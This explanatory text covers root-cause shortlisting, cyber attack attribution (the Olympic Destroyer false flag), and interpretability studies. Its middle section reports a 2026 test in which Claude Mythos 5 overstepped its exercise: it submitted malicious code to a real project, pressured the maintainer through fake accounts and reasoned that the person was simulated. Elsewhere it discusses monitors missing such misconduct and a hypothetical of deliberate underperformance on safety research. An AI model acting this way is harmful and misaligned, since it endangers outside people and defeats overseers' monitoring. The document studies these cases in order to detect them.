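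With the full list, the team can check the configuration first because that takes only five minutes. Starting there, the team will need an average of 56 minutes to find the cause or rule out all three, compared with 72 if it works in order of probability. The general rule is to divide each probability by the time needed to check it and start with the highest result.

A shortlist needs its own baseline, since longer lists are right more often by luck. In a 30-step log, one random step has a 3% chance of being the decisive one, while a list of four random steps has a 13% chance of including it. Someone also has to recognise the right answer on the list. Tran and colleagues report the best score among each model's top five answers, which they describe as an upper limit on what a person choosing from the list could achieve.

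How a system draws up its shortlist also affects its accuracy. Liao and colleagues have GPT-4o select up to four candidates and then judge, for each one, whether correcting it would have prevented the failure. The final answer was the right step 19% of the time when GPT-4o picked candidates directly from the hand-crafted logs, and 33% when it first traced how errors spread and where agents got stuck in loops. The final check was the same in both cases. That check can't recover a step missing from the shortlist, so a shortlist should always include a "none of these" option.

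## Naming the actor and the motive after an attack or AI misconduct

People who break into computer systems may leave misleading traces on purpose, whereas a faulty load balancer leaves them only by accident. An investigator of a break-in therefore has to ask both what a clue suggests and who might have wanted it to suggest that.

### The levels of a cyber attribution

Investigators usually try to answer five questions about a suspected intrusion. Did it happen? Which techniques did the intruders use? Does the incident belong with earlier ones in a *cluster* of activity, for instance because they were all controlled from the same servers? Which named group is behind the cluster? Is that group state-sponsored?

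Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, argue that attribution means reducing uncertainty on three levels, rather than solving a problem that investigators either solve or don't. At the tactical level, investigators ask how the attack worked; at the operational level, what kind of attacker planned it; and at the strategic level, who is responsible and why. They can answer much of the tactical question from code and server logs, but the strategic question usually also requires intelligence and a judgment about who stood to gain.

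The answers to the five questions don't nest from broad to narrow, even though the questions seem to be in that order. A technique is evidence about a group, not a broader category that contains it. The last two levels, group and state, can even be in reverse order. If a group belongs to a state's intelligence service, naming the group entails naming the state, so the state is the broader answer.

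Suppose groups R1 and R2 both work for state R, and the probabilities that they carried out an attack are 0.35 and 0.30. A group from state N has a probability of 0.20, and everyone else together has 0.15. The probability that state R was responsible is then 0.65, although no single group reaches 0.5. The state isn't always harder to identify than the group, but investigators tend to name it last because accusing a government has serious consequences. If a group's link to its government is in doubt, identifying the group doesn't establish which state was responsible.

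Groups also share tools. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, points out that two groups may take code from the same source, which makes their attacks look alike. Some groups deliberately copy a rival's features to mislead analysts.

Group names also complicate scoring. The Russian security company Kaspersky uses the name Sofacy for a group that one American company calls APT28 and another calls Fancy Bear. Each company defines a group by the incidents it has seen, so two names may cover mostly the same activity without being exact synonyms. The reference answers therefore need a rule for groups that only partly overlap, as well as the usual aliases.

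Government standards for wording help if analysts apply them to each level separately. The US intelligence community's Directive 203 (2015) defines "unlikely" as a probability of 20–45%, "likely" as 55–80% and "very likely" as 80–95%. It separates these probabilities from an analyst's confidence, which depends on the quality of the sources and reasoning, and prohibits analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence.

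In the example above, state R is "likely" at 0.65. Group R1 is the best single guess, but it is "unlikely" at 0.35. The natural sentence "this was likely R1, a group working for state R" would apply the state's probability to the group.

### Olympic Destroyer

In February 2018, just before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware temporarily paralysed the Games' computer systems and shut down display monitors, according to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018). Researchers named the malware Olympic Destroyer. It included a *wiper*, a component that destroys files. It also hit two resort hotels, a supplier of ski resort software, and the IT company Atos in France, according to Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game*.

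Several security companies soon identified the code they believed the Olympic Destroyer attackers had used, but they and others had much more trouble tracing its origin. Silicon UK's *Olympic Destroyer Malware Used False Flags* describes how, within weeks, different people had attributed the attack to Russia, China and North Korea. At least two of these attributions had to be wrong unless the countries had worked together.

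The case for blaming North Korea began with the wiper. One of its routines overwrote files with zeros, 4,096 bytes at a time, much as a program from Lazarus did, a group that investigators link to North Korea. But the Lazarus version also renamed and deleted each file. Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, called the similarity "no more than a weak link".

A second clue, the Rich header, looked far stronger. This is a record that Microsoft's programming tools leave inside a program of the components used to build it. The header in the Olympic wiper exactly matched one in earlier Lazarus programs, and according to SecurityWeek, Kaspersky found it in no other files in its database.

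Kaspersky's researchers then investigated at one of the targets in South Korea and found details that didn't fit Lazarus. One of them, Igor Soumenkov, examined the wiper more closely and found that its header was forged and had no connection with the rest of the program. The researchers concluded that someone had copied the header from a Lazarus file. This conclusion was supported by another version of the wiper, which somebody in France had uploaded to a virus-scanning service on February 9.

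A likelihood ratio shows why the header was so persuasive and what was missing. Suppose a Lazarus wiper would certainly have this header, and one in 10,000 unrelated programs would have it by coincidence. The ratio for Lazarus is then 10,000, and the match would raise the probability of Lazarus from 20% to 99.96%.

But another attacker could also have forged the header. If one in 20 other attackers would plant it, the ratio falls to about 20, and the probability of Lazarus rises only to 83%. Kaspersky could use its database to show that coincidental matches were rare, but not how often attackers would forge one. Vitaly Kamluk of Kaspersky told SecurityWeek that, as far as the company knew, nobody had previously used this kind of evidence for attribution. An attacker may choose to forge a clue because it has no history of forgery.

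Once the header was known to be copied, it was no longer evidence that Lazarus was responsible. It counted somewhat against that conclusion, because Lazarus could have used a genuine header. It didn't show who had copied it. In March 2018, Kaspersky called the attribution "still an open question", but noted that some of the attackers' methods, including their choice of hosting and privacy services, resembled earlier activity by Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group.

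*Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case page from NATO's cyber defence research centre, CCDCOE, cites a British government statement of October 19, 2020 that blamed Russia for the attack. On the same day, US prosecutors announced charges against six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over a series of attacks that included this one. The officers belonged to Unit 74455, which security companies usually call Sandworm. Sofacy is the usual name for a different GRU unit, so anyone who had concluded from Kaspersky's observation that Sofacy was responsible would have had the right country and agency but the wrong unit.

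The table sets out what the evidence supported at each level five days after the attack.

| Level | Supported by mid-February 2018 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Destructive malware had disrupted the Games | Nobody overturned this |
| Techniques | The malware wiped files and spread through networks | Nobody overturned this |
| Cluster | Resemblances to several groups' code, none conclusive | Kaspersky showed that the closest match to Lazarus was a forgery |
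| Group | No name | US prosecutors charged officers of the Sandworm unit |
| State | No name | Britain and the US blamed Russia |

One company claimed only what the evidence supported. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed*, published on February 14, 2018, said that the code similarities had produced many leads but "no conclusive attribution". It added that finding code resembling several unconnected groups' work in one program might itself indicate a false flag. This reasoning did not depend on knowing about the header, and it was published more than three weeks before Kaspersky announced the forgery.

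A short report at that level could have read:

> Destructive malware disrupted the Games' computer systems. It wipes files and can spread quickly through a network, so other organisations should take precautions now. Parts of its code resemble the tools of several groups. Shared or copied code could explain this, and we do not name a group or a state.

Defenders would have lost very little. They needed to know how the malware spread to stop it, and the advice for stopping it was the same whether the attackers were in Moscow or Pyongyang. A government considering sanctions would have had to wait, which was the right course given the evidence.

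### Testing language models on groups and techniques

CTIBench, which Alam and colleagues released in 2024, was an early test of language models on this kind of work. In one task, a model reads a published attack report with the names of the group and its malware removed, and has to name the group. An alias counts as correct, and a related group counts as "plausible". The benchmark reports the correct and plausible rates separately.

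That separation matters because an answer that earns partial credit for naming a related group is more useful to some readers than to others. Answering "Sofacy" for an attack by Sandworm would help a diplomat, who needs the country, but not a prosecutor, who has to charge particular officers. Groups can also be related only by shared tools, so a "plausible" answer may have the wrong country too.

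In another CTIBench task, models list the techniques in a description of an attack, using the ATT&CK catalogue from the American non-profit MITRE. The catalogue's levels do nest. For example, phishing with a malicious attachment is a sub-technique of phishing. The task covers only the main techniques, so a good score is little evidence that a model can identify sub-techniques. A fuller test would score both levels and report conditional fine accuracy for the sub-techniques.

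A test built on published reports has two weaknesses when the task is to name a group. The incident may be in the model's training data, and removing the group's name leaves dates, victims and malware behavior that can identify the incident. The reference answer is also the original analysts' conclusion, which may be wrong. A benchmark made from early reports on Olympic Destroyer could have marked the wrong answer, "Lazarus", as correct. A better test would include cases with planted clues and cases where the right answer is that the evidence doesn't identify a group.

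### The July 2026 incident

With an AI agent, by contrast, the logs usually show which model acted and what it did, and the dispute is about why it did it.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

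In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), a news report, cites Anthropic's account that the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended way into the network and that the model tried permitted methods before it went outside the exercise. These details matter for judging the motive.

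All of this is on record, as is the model's written reasoning, in which it called the people it was targeting "personas". That suggests a fairly innocent explanation, that Mythos 5 attacked because it mistook real people for characters in the exercise. But the written reasoning doesn't establish the motive. The model might instead have concluded that the target was unreal because that allowed it to finish the task.

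These explanations make different predictions. If the mistake caused the attack, correcting it should stop the attack. If the task came first, the model should continue the attack and find new reasons for it.

### What the replays tested

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced wording that described real people as simulated. They then added as many as 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. In some trials the model resumed the task, with another system imitating the internet, and in others it answered direct questions about the maintainer.

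Anthropic ran its own replays from several points in the log. The table combines AISI's results with Anthropic's, which come from Bot Mutiny.

| Replay | Starting point | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early | None | Began the attack in 83% |
| Anthropic | Early | The model's reasoning now noted possible harm to real people | Began the attack in 13% |
| Anthropic | Middle or late | None | Stopped in 2% |
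| Anthropic | Middle or late | The record now showed that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |
| AISI | Just before submitting the code | 16 clarifications | Continued in 25 of 25 |
| AISI | Just before submitting the code | 16 clarifications and an explicit instruction not to attack | Continued in 3 of 25 |

AISI's results are hard to explain as a simple mistake. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 would usually say, when asked, that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but its attack rate didn't fall even after 16 clarifications.

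This doesn't prove that the model "knew" the target was real while it attacked, because the answers it gives when questioned may not affect what it does during the task. Järviniemi and colleagues also questioned it after every turn of the runs with 16 clarifications. The longer it worked, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, though nothing it had found supported that change. So the model may still have held a false belief during the attack, but one it kept returning to rather than a misunderstanding that a correction could remove.

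The justifications support the same conclusion. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was invented. Many human programmers keep such a file, so it is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. In 34%, the model argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of it, which assumes what it needs to show. In 12%, it took the date, 2026, as evidence that the environment was fake.

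All the invalid arguments favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 made more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a general lack of ability is a poor explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to complete the task. However, the researchers knew the maintainer was real, and may have missed bad arguments for that conclusion, because people tend to examine arguments more closely when they know the conclusion is false.

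Timing seemed to matter in Anthropic's replays. Adding a concern about harm to the model's own reasoning early on prevented most attacks, but showing late in the attack that the developers were real made almost no difference. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" explains this. However, the edits also differed in content, so the model may respond to a concern about harm but ignore a bare fact about the developers, regardless of timing. Making the same edit at both points would help to separate these explanations.

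The explicit instruction also had a large effect, cutting the attacks from 25 of 25 runs to 3 of 25. With so few runs, the true rate with the instruction could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%. Mythos 5 mostly obeyed a direct prohibition, but facts that implied the same prohibition had no visible effect.

One weakness of all the replays is that their targets really were simulated, so a model that suspected this would have been right. Järviniemi and colleagues think the problem is too small to undermine their main findings on Mythos 5, but they left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the main comparison because it so often recognised the simulation.

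### From one incident to a tendency

Saying that Mythos 5 tends to do this requires more evidence than saying that it did. AISI tested for such a tendency by putting eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises in which they could attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried to.

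The same good result can have different causes. Opus 5.5's reasoning for holding back was mainly that the attack was harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5's was mainly that there were practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might well behave differently if the obstacles disappeared, so someone who saw only the two zeros might wrongly conclude that both models respected the limits of the exercise.

The lower rates for Anthropic's newer models are ambiguous as well. Those models more often raised the possibility that they were in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising when they are being tested.

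The wording of a question can also change how inconsistent a model's answers and actions appear. In the replays of the original incident, six of seven models often attacked even though they answered, when asked, that this would harm a real person. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the inconsistency was clear in just three of them. A report that a model "knew it was doing wrong" should therefore include the question the model answered.

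A defensible account of the July incident is that Mythos 5 attacked a real project, that its stated reason for treating the maintainer as simulated was unsound, and that correcting this belief late in the run did not stop it. It is reasonable to hypothesize that the model put the task ahead of the evidence. The hypothesis that training taught it to do so is more speculative, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not test it because they had no access to the details of the model's training. Neither the logs nor the replays support the claim that the model wanted to hurt the maintainer.

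Uncertainty about motive can make misconduct harder to detect. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that one of its monitoring systems would probably have missed the misconduct in a similar incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made the action look acceptable. A monitor can avoid part of this problem by judging the action against the limits of the task before reading the explanation.

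Sometimes even the act would be hard to detect. Suppose a model completes 40% of a set of coding tasks when the instructions describe the work as product development, but only 25% of equally difficult tasks when they describe it as safety research, and it never mentions the difference. No single log would reveal misconduct, because a model can fail a hard task honestly. Comparing the results would show that the description affects the work, but not why. The model might be holding back on purpose, or the description might lead it to use a worse method. If its reasoning also contained objections to the research, deliberate underperformance would become more plausible, but training could have separately caused both the objections and the weaker work.

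## Explanations of what happens inside a model

When investigators can't tell from logs or replays why a model did something, as with Mythos 5's attack in July 2026, they may try to look inside the model. A language model turns each *token*, a word or part of a word, into a long list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer. The list for one token at one layer is called an *activation*. Activations are easy to record, but people can't understand the raw numbers, so researchers have built tools that describe them in words.

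These descriptions often get the theme right but the details wrong. They are also harder to check than most of the judgments in earlier sections. A lab's records may show whether its model wrote a text, and engineers can usually find the cause of an outage, but nobody has a record of what an activation represents.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a tool that turns an activation into English and then tries to recover the activation from the English alone. It uses two adapted copies of the model under study, and works like this:

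1. The researchers run a text through the original model, which they leave unchanged, and record the activation at one token, usually about two thirds of the way through the layers.
2. The first copy, the *verbaliser*, gets a prompt that asks for a description of an activation, with the activation inserted where the numbers for a word would normally go. It writes four or five short snippets of text.
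3. The second copy, the *reconstructor*, reads only those snippets and produces a list of numbers.
4. Training rewards the verbaliser when the two lists are close, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring them closer.

The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained*:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the text was no help, and 1 means perfect recovery. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached 0.6 to 0.8 with three Claude models.

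Before they were adapted, the copies produced nonsense, because the verbaliser had never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and summarise what a language model might be attending to at the end of each one. They first trained both copies on these summaries, which was enough for a score of 0.3 to 0.4. During the later training, a penalty kept the verbaliser's writing close to this initial style. The reconstruction score itself doesn't require the writing to be readable or true.

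### Themes, details and repetition

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the tool for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts to find out which claims are accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5 then split each description into checkable claims and judged how specific each one was and whether the text supported it. For a passage about Korean historical records, "content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records" is a claim about the theme. A claim that the passage names a figure called Jungjong is more specific, and an alleged quotation is more specific still.

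The text supported claims about themes more often than claims about specific details. Most of the false claims were at least related to the text, like the claim that the Korean passage mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the official annals of the Joseon dynasty. Someone who knew only the passage's theme might easily have guessed that it mentioned them.

The researchers also ran the tool on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token appeared at the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. But the ten descriptions aren't independent. Neighbouring activations contain much of the same information, and the same verbaliser describes them all, so it could make the same plausible guess each time.

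Both findings cover only claims about the text the model was reading. An auditor usually cares more about claims such as "the model is planning to mislead the user", and nobody knows whether those are wrong more often or less often.

### Why the training permits false details

The reward depends on how close the reconstructed activation is to the original, not on whether the explanation is true. If an activation mostly encodes "Korean royal records", a false mention of the annals can still help the reconstructor approximate it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction most, followed by related false claims and then unrelated false claims. The differences were noisy, but they suggest that a false claim can earn a reward by being related to the subject.

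The practice summaries probably contribute too. Opus 4.5 wrote them with instructions to "be specific and precise" and an invitation to include examples from the text. Opus could read the text, but the verbaliser has only one activation. If that activation contains the theme but not the name, the verbaliser can imitate such a summary only by making up a name.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. Suppose the verbaliser swapped "Texas" and "California" everywhere, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. The reconstructions would be as good as before, but a human reader would get the wrong state every time.

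Denamganaï describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which a tool was trained on deliberately implausible summaries. Its reconstruction score was 0.68, close to the normal version's 0.70, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal version.

### Useful descriptions with mostly unsupported claims

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured separately how useful the descriptions are and how many of their claims the source text supports. To measure usefulness, they gave a language model only the description and had it answer multiple-choice questions about the source text, such as its topic, its tense or whether it contained a certain name. To measure support, they gave the same model the source text as well and had it split the description into claims and mark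 each one as supported, contradicted or unsupported.

In tests of four tools that Anthropic had released for open models, the tools' descriptions led to the right answer for 79% to 86% of the questions, yet 76% to 93% of their claims were contradicted or unsupported. Both figures can be high because they measure different things. If a description has one correct theme and three invented details, 75% of its claims are unsupported, but a reader who is asked only about the theme will answer correctly. Some questions also had only two possible answers, so a guess would often be right.

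One source text gave a singer's stage name, Jonn Hart, and real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was about somebody's real name, but gave it as Kristopher Ellis, then the surname as Scott Gellell, then the full name as Tracy Ellzell. Because these names disagree, a careful reader would know to distrust them even without the source text.

"Unsupported" doesn't always mean false, though. If a model plans to end the next line of a poem with "rabbit" and that word hasn't appeared in the text yet, a correct description of the plan could count as unsupported. The measure therefore works better for catching invented facts about a text than for judging claims about what the model is doing.

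Training added some real detail. Lek and colleagues compared each text's description with the description of a very similar text that had a different answer, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". At the start of training, the text's own description typically made the correct answer two to three times as probable as the other description did. After a few hundred training steps, it was three to eleven times as probable. But the share of unsupported claims also rose in all three open models they retrained, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that it stayed roughly flat in Claude models. The two teams used different models and judges, which may explain the disagreement.

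### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues argue that the usual reward overlooks some true information, and they illustrate this with four arrows. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and that both the activation H and the reconstructor's guess u have length 1. The squared distance between them is

‖H − u‖² = 2 − 2(H · u)

H · u averages to zero over the four directions for any guess, so the expected error is 2. If the verbaliser correctly describes the arrow as horizontal, that halves the possibilities by ruling out up and down, but right and left still cancel, so the expected error remains 2.

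The proposed remedy, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description, and trains it to remove the noise. For example, if the noisy copy is an arrow midway between right and up, the description "horizontal" indicates that the original arrow pointed right. The verbaliser's reward depends on how well the reconstructor removes the noise, summed over many noise levels.

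The table compares Flow-NLA with the standard method on the three models that Lek and colleagues retrained.

| Model | Right answers, standard | Right answers, Flow-NLA | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard | Unsupported or contradicted claims, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7% | 80.3% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 83.8% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% | 72.8% |

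Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported claims by 9 to 17 percentage points and barely changed how often a reader could answer the questions, but most claims were still unsupported. With the standard reward, that share rose by up to 11 points after the practice stage, so most of the problem existed before the reward had any effect. Neither reward checks claims against the text. Lek and colleagues note that adding such a check could bias the descriptions away from what the activation contains.

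### The right conversation, the wrong account

Even an unreliable description might help a reader choose between two accounts of what happened. Denamganaï tested this with 96 real conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote short, true accounts of details such as the topic and the user's requests. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims, such as changing a "reality-shifting" adventure to a "time-traveling" one.

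Several *monitors*, programs that rank the accounts, worked from different evidence. A monitor's score is the share of false accounts that it ranks below the true one, so guessing gives 0.5. Some false accounts are easy to spot from their wording, so Denamganaï also ran each monitor with evidence from an unrelated conversation. The *gain* is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the right evidence covers:

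gain = (score − score with unrelated evidence) / (1 − score with unrelated evidence)

A language model scored 0.615 after reading the descriptions and 0.563 with unrelated descriptions, a gain of 12%. The table gives the main results for Qwen. In the last column, only the true account was reworded.

| Evidence | Monitor | Score for finding the right conversation | Gain on close false accounts | Gain after rewording |
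|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Language model | 0.97 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Description | Language model | 0.86 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Description | Reconstructor | 0.79 | 17.8% | 2.0% (not significant) |
| Activation | Reconstructor | 0.80 | 17.7% | 2.4% (not significant) |
| Activation | Linear probe | 0.86 | 17.3% | 4.9% (not significant) |

All five monitors could usually tell which conversation an account belonged to, but only the one with the transcript could reliably tell a true account from a close false one. The reconstructor and the probe lost most of their small advantage when the wording changed, so they had probably responded to the phrasing more than to the facts. The language model that read the descriptions did better for Gemma, with a gain of about 25%, but still far below what the transcript allows.

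The verbaliser may not have caused all of this. Each description came from the activation at a single token near the end of a conversation, which may not contain what the user asked for much earlier. The comparison also favoured the transcript, because Denamganaï kept only false accounts that a judge with the transcript could reject.

A second experiment shows that an activation can contain information that its description omits. The models answered multiple-choice questions, some with a hint such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion. To find out whether the hint had caused an answer, Denamganaï asked the same question without it. A linear probe trained on labelled examples could partly tell from the activations whether the hint had caused the answer. It scored 0.73 and 0.72 on Qwen's two sets of questions, and 0.87 and 0.76 on Gemma's, where 0.5 is chance. But none of the 465 descriptions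 for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint.

An auditor therefore can't clear a model just because the descriptions don't mention a suspicious motive. Descriptions of other tokens might have mentioned the hint, but these descriptions came from the point just before the answer, where the probe worked best for Qwen.

### Identifying a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give a philosophical account of the same problem. Suppose a state is described as active on apologetic words, such as "sorry", and as used by the model to choose a gentler way to give bad news. The first half of the description *identifies* the state by where it occurs, and the second half *characterises* it by what it does. The reconstructor may need only the first half. Replacing the second half with "the model is estimating the reader's social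 class" would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed activation.

They compare this to a police lineup. A witness may describe a suspect well enough for police to pick the person out, but the description doesn't show what the suspect did that night. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' deletion test doesn't address this objection, because it covered only claims about the text.

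Šekrst and Geld prefer to test an explanation by changing something inside the model, because a wrong explanation would predict the wrong effect. In an earlier study they describe, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

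The strongest reply to the objection comes from interventions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran. They gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. At the end of that line, the description indicated a plan to finish with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. With a strong enough change, "rabbit" disappeared and the model usually ended with "mouse" or "house", though only about half the attempts worked properly.

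The same description also included an invented line about wearing a white jacket. The intervention supports the description's claim about the rhyme, but not the rest of the description.

Adding the numbers for "mouse" might just make a model more likely to write "mouse". A second test avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and altered the activation to match. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change, even though the edit named no number. However, the original behavior was fragile, and the experiment did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public service.

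Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influences the choice, but they say the state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. All three would respond to the edit in the same way, so the experiment supports "this state affects whether the answer is even" much better than "the model believes that even numbers earn a reward".

Another reply comes from an auditing test. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. AI auditors that used the tool but did not see the training data found this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for auditors without the tool, according to Anthropic. The descriptions sometimes included the name of the fictional Oxford study from which the model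 had learned about these flaws.

Here a specific detail was right and useful. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, so it may have already known about the study instead of reading it from the activation. The detail is still evidence that the model has learned about the study, because both copies share that knowledge, but it is much weaker evidence that the study influenced a particular answer.

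The reply is weakest for a model's unstated suspicions. Descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations suggested that the model recognised it was being tested on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, against less than 1% of real conversations. Making test questions more realistic tended to lower such rates. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that only detects artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way. The evidence supports a difference between tests and ordinary use, but doesn't establish that the model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn against reading these percentages as the model's degree of belief.

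### Detecting an inserted concept and naming it

A simpler way to find out what is happening inside a model is to ask it. Researchers can check its answer by inserting a concept themselves. They measure the difference between the model's activations on prompts about a concept, such as bread, and on neutral prompts, then add that difference to its activations during a conversation. They then ask the model whether it detects an inserted thought and what the thought is about. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced this test in 2025.

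A model may report that something unusual happened, that researchers inserted a concept, or that the concept was "bread". Each later claim implies the earlier ones, so a model may be right that something unusual happened and wrong about everything more specific.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an insertion in 4% to 54% of its coherent answers and named the right concept in 1% to 14%. Llama reported an insertion in 4% to 32% and named the right concept in 1% to 13%. Neither model reported an insertion in the trials without one, but with only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, false-alarm rates of several percent remain possible.

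When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases (74.8%). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had inserted. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is *content-agnostic*, meaning that the models detect that something happened but not what.

Three further experiments support this:

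- The researchers put the inserted word, such as "Bread", into the model's earlier reply. This raised the rate of correct names by up to 17.7 points in Qwen, but the detection rate by no more than 11.4.
- They stopped the insertion before the model began its answer. Qwen detected insertions about as often as before, but for later layers it mentioned the right concept much less.
- They measured when the concept appeared in the answer. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words. Right ones came later, after about 43 words for insertions at one layer.

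A continuing insertion probably pushes the model towards talking about bread, so it eventually says "bread" without having recognised anything. If so, a correct name is weak evidence that the model can read its own state.

### Evidence that the concept is still there

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inserted one of nine concepts into the first part of a conversation with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, stopped the insertion, and then asked the model to choose the concept from a numbered list. They shuffled the list between trials so that a general tendency to say the inserted word couldn't produce the right number. They found more information about the concept in the model's middle and later layers than in its final answer.

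With the best of 24 prompts, the layers carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which concept had been inserted, which is roughly like narrowing nine equally likely options to three. The readings were right for "programming" 99.9% of the time and for "death" 89% of the time, but never for "cats" or "bread". With the prompt that accurately described the insertion, the layers carried 0.61 bits, or 1.05 when the researchers added a document arguing that such introspection is possible.

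This shows that the concept leaves a trace after the insertion ends, but not that the model uses the trace when it reports on itself. Lederman and Mahowald make this objection, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept it. The amount of information about the concept was highest with a prompt under which the model detected insertions no better than chance. Across all 24 prompts, however, better detection went with more information, though the researchers found no significant link in two larger models.

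The two studies therefore contradict each other less than they seem to, because the first concerns models' statements and the second concerns what researchers can recover from the models' layers. As in the hint experiment, a model can contain information that is missing from its explanations.

### Whether detection is an artefact

Even a model's broad report that it detects an inserted thought may be weaker evidence of detection than it seems, because inserting a concept could make the model more likely to say yes to odd questions in general. At many layers, Qwen3-235B reported an insertion in another model about as often as one in itself. At one setting where its detection of insertions in itself looked more convincing, it still claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald argue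 that some real detection remains, because the model said yes more often to the original question in the layers they chose to study.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that insertions hardly changed answers to plain factual questions, and that random changes of the same size had almost no effect. But on questions that the model often got wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, insertions raised the probability of "yes" by up to 26 points, compared with up to 39 for the question about insertions. Part of the effect may therefore be a response to uncertainty.

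Pearson-Vogel and colleagues describe work by Singh and colleagues that takes the objection further. In that work, models that passed the detection test couldn't reliably tell a change to their activations from a matching change to the text they were reading. They may be noticing only that something is odd, rather than that someone has altered their internal state. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' own test, the model also did about equally well when the prompt wrongly said that researchers had retrained it. This evidence gives reasonable support, at some settings, to a model's report that something is unusual. It gives less support to a report that someone inserted a concept, and the name of the concept needs separate confirmation.

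### Feature labels that are too broad or too narrow

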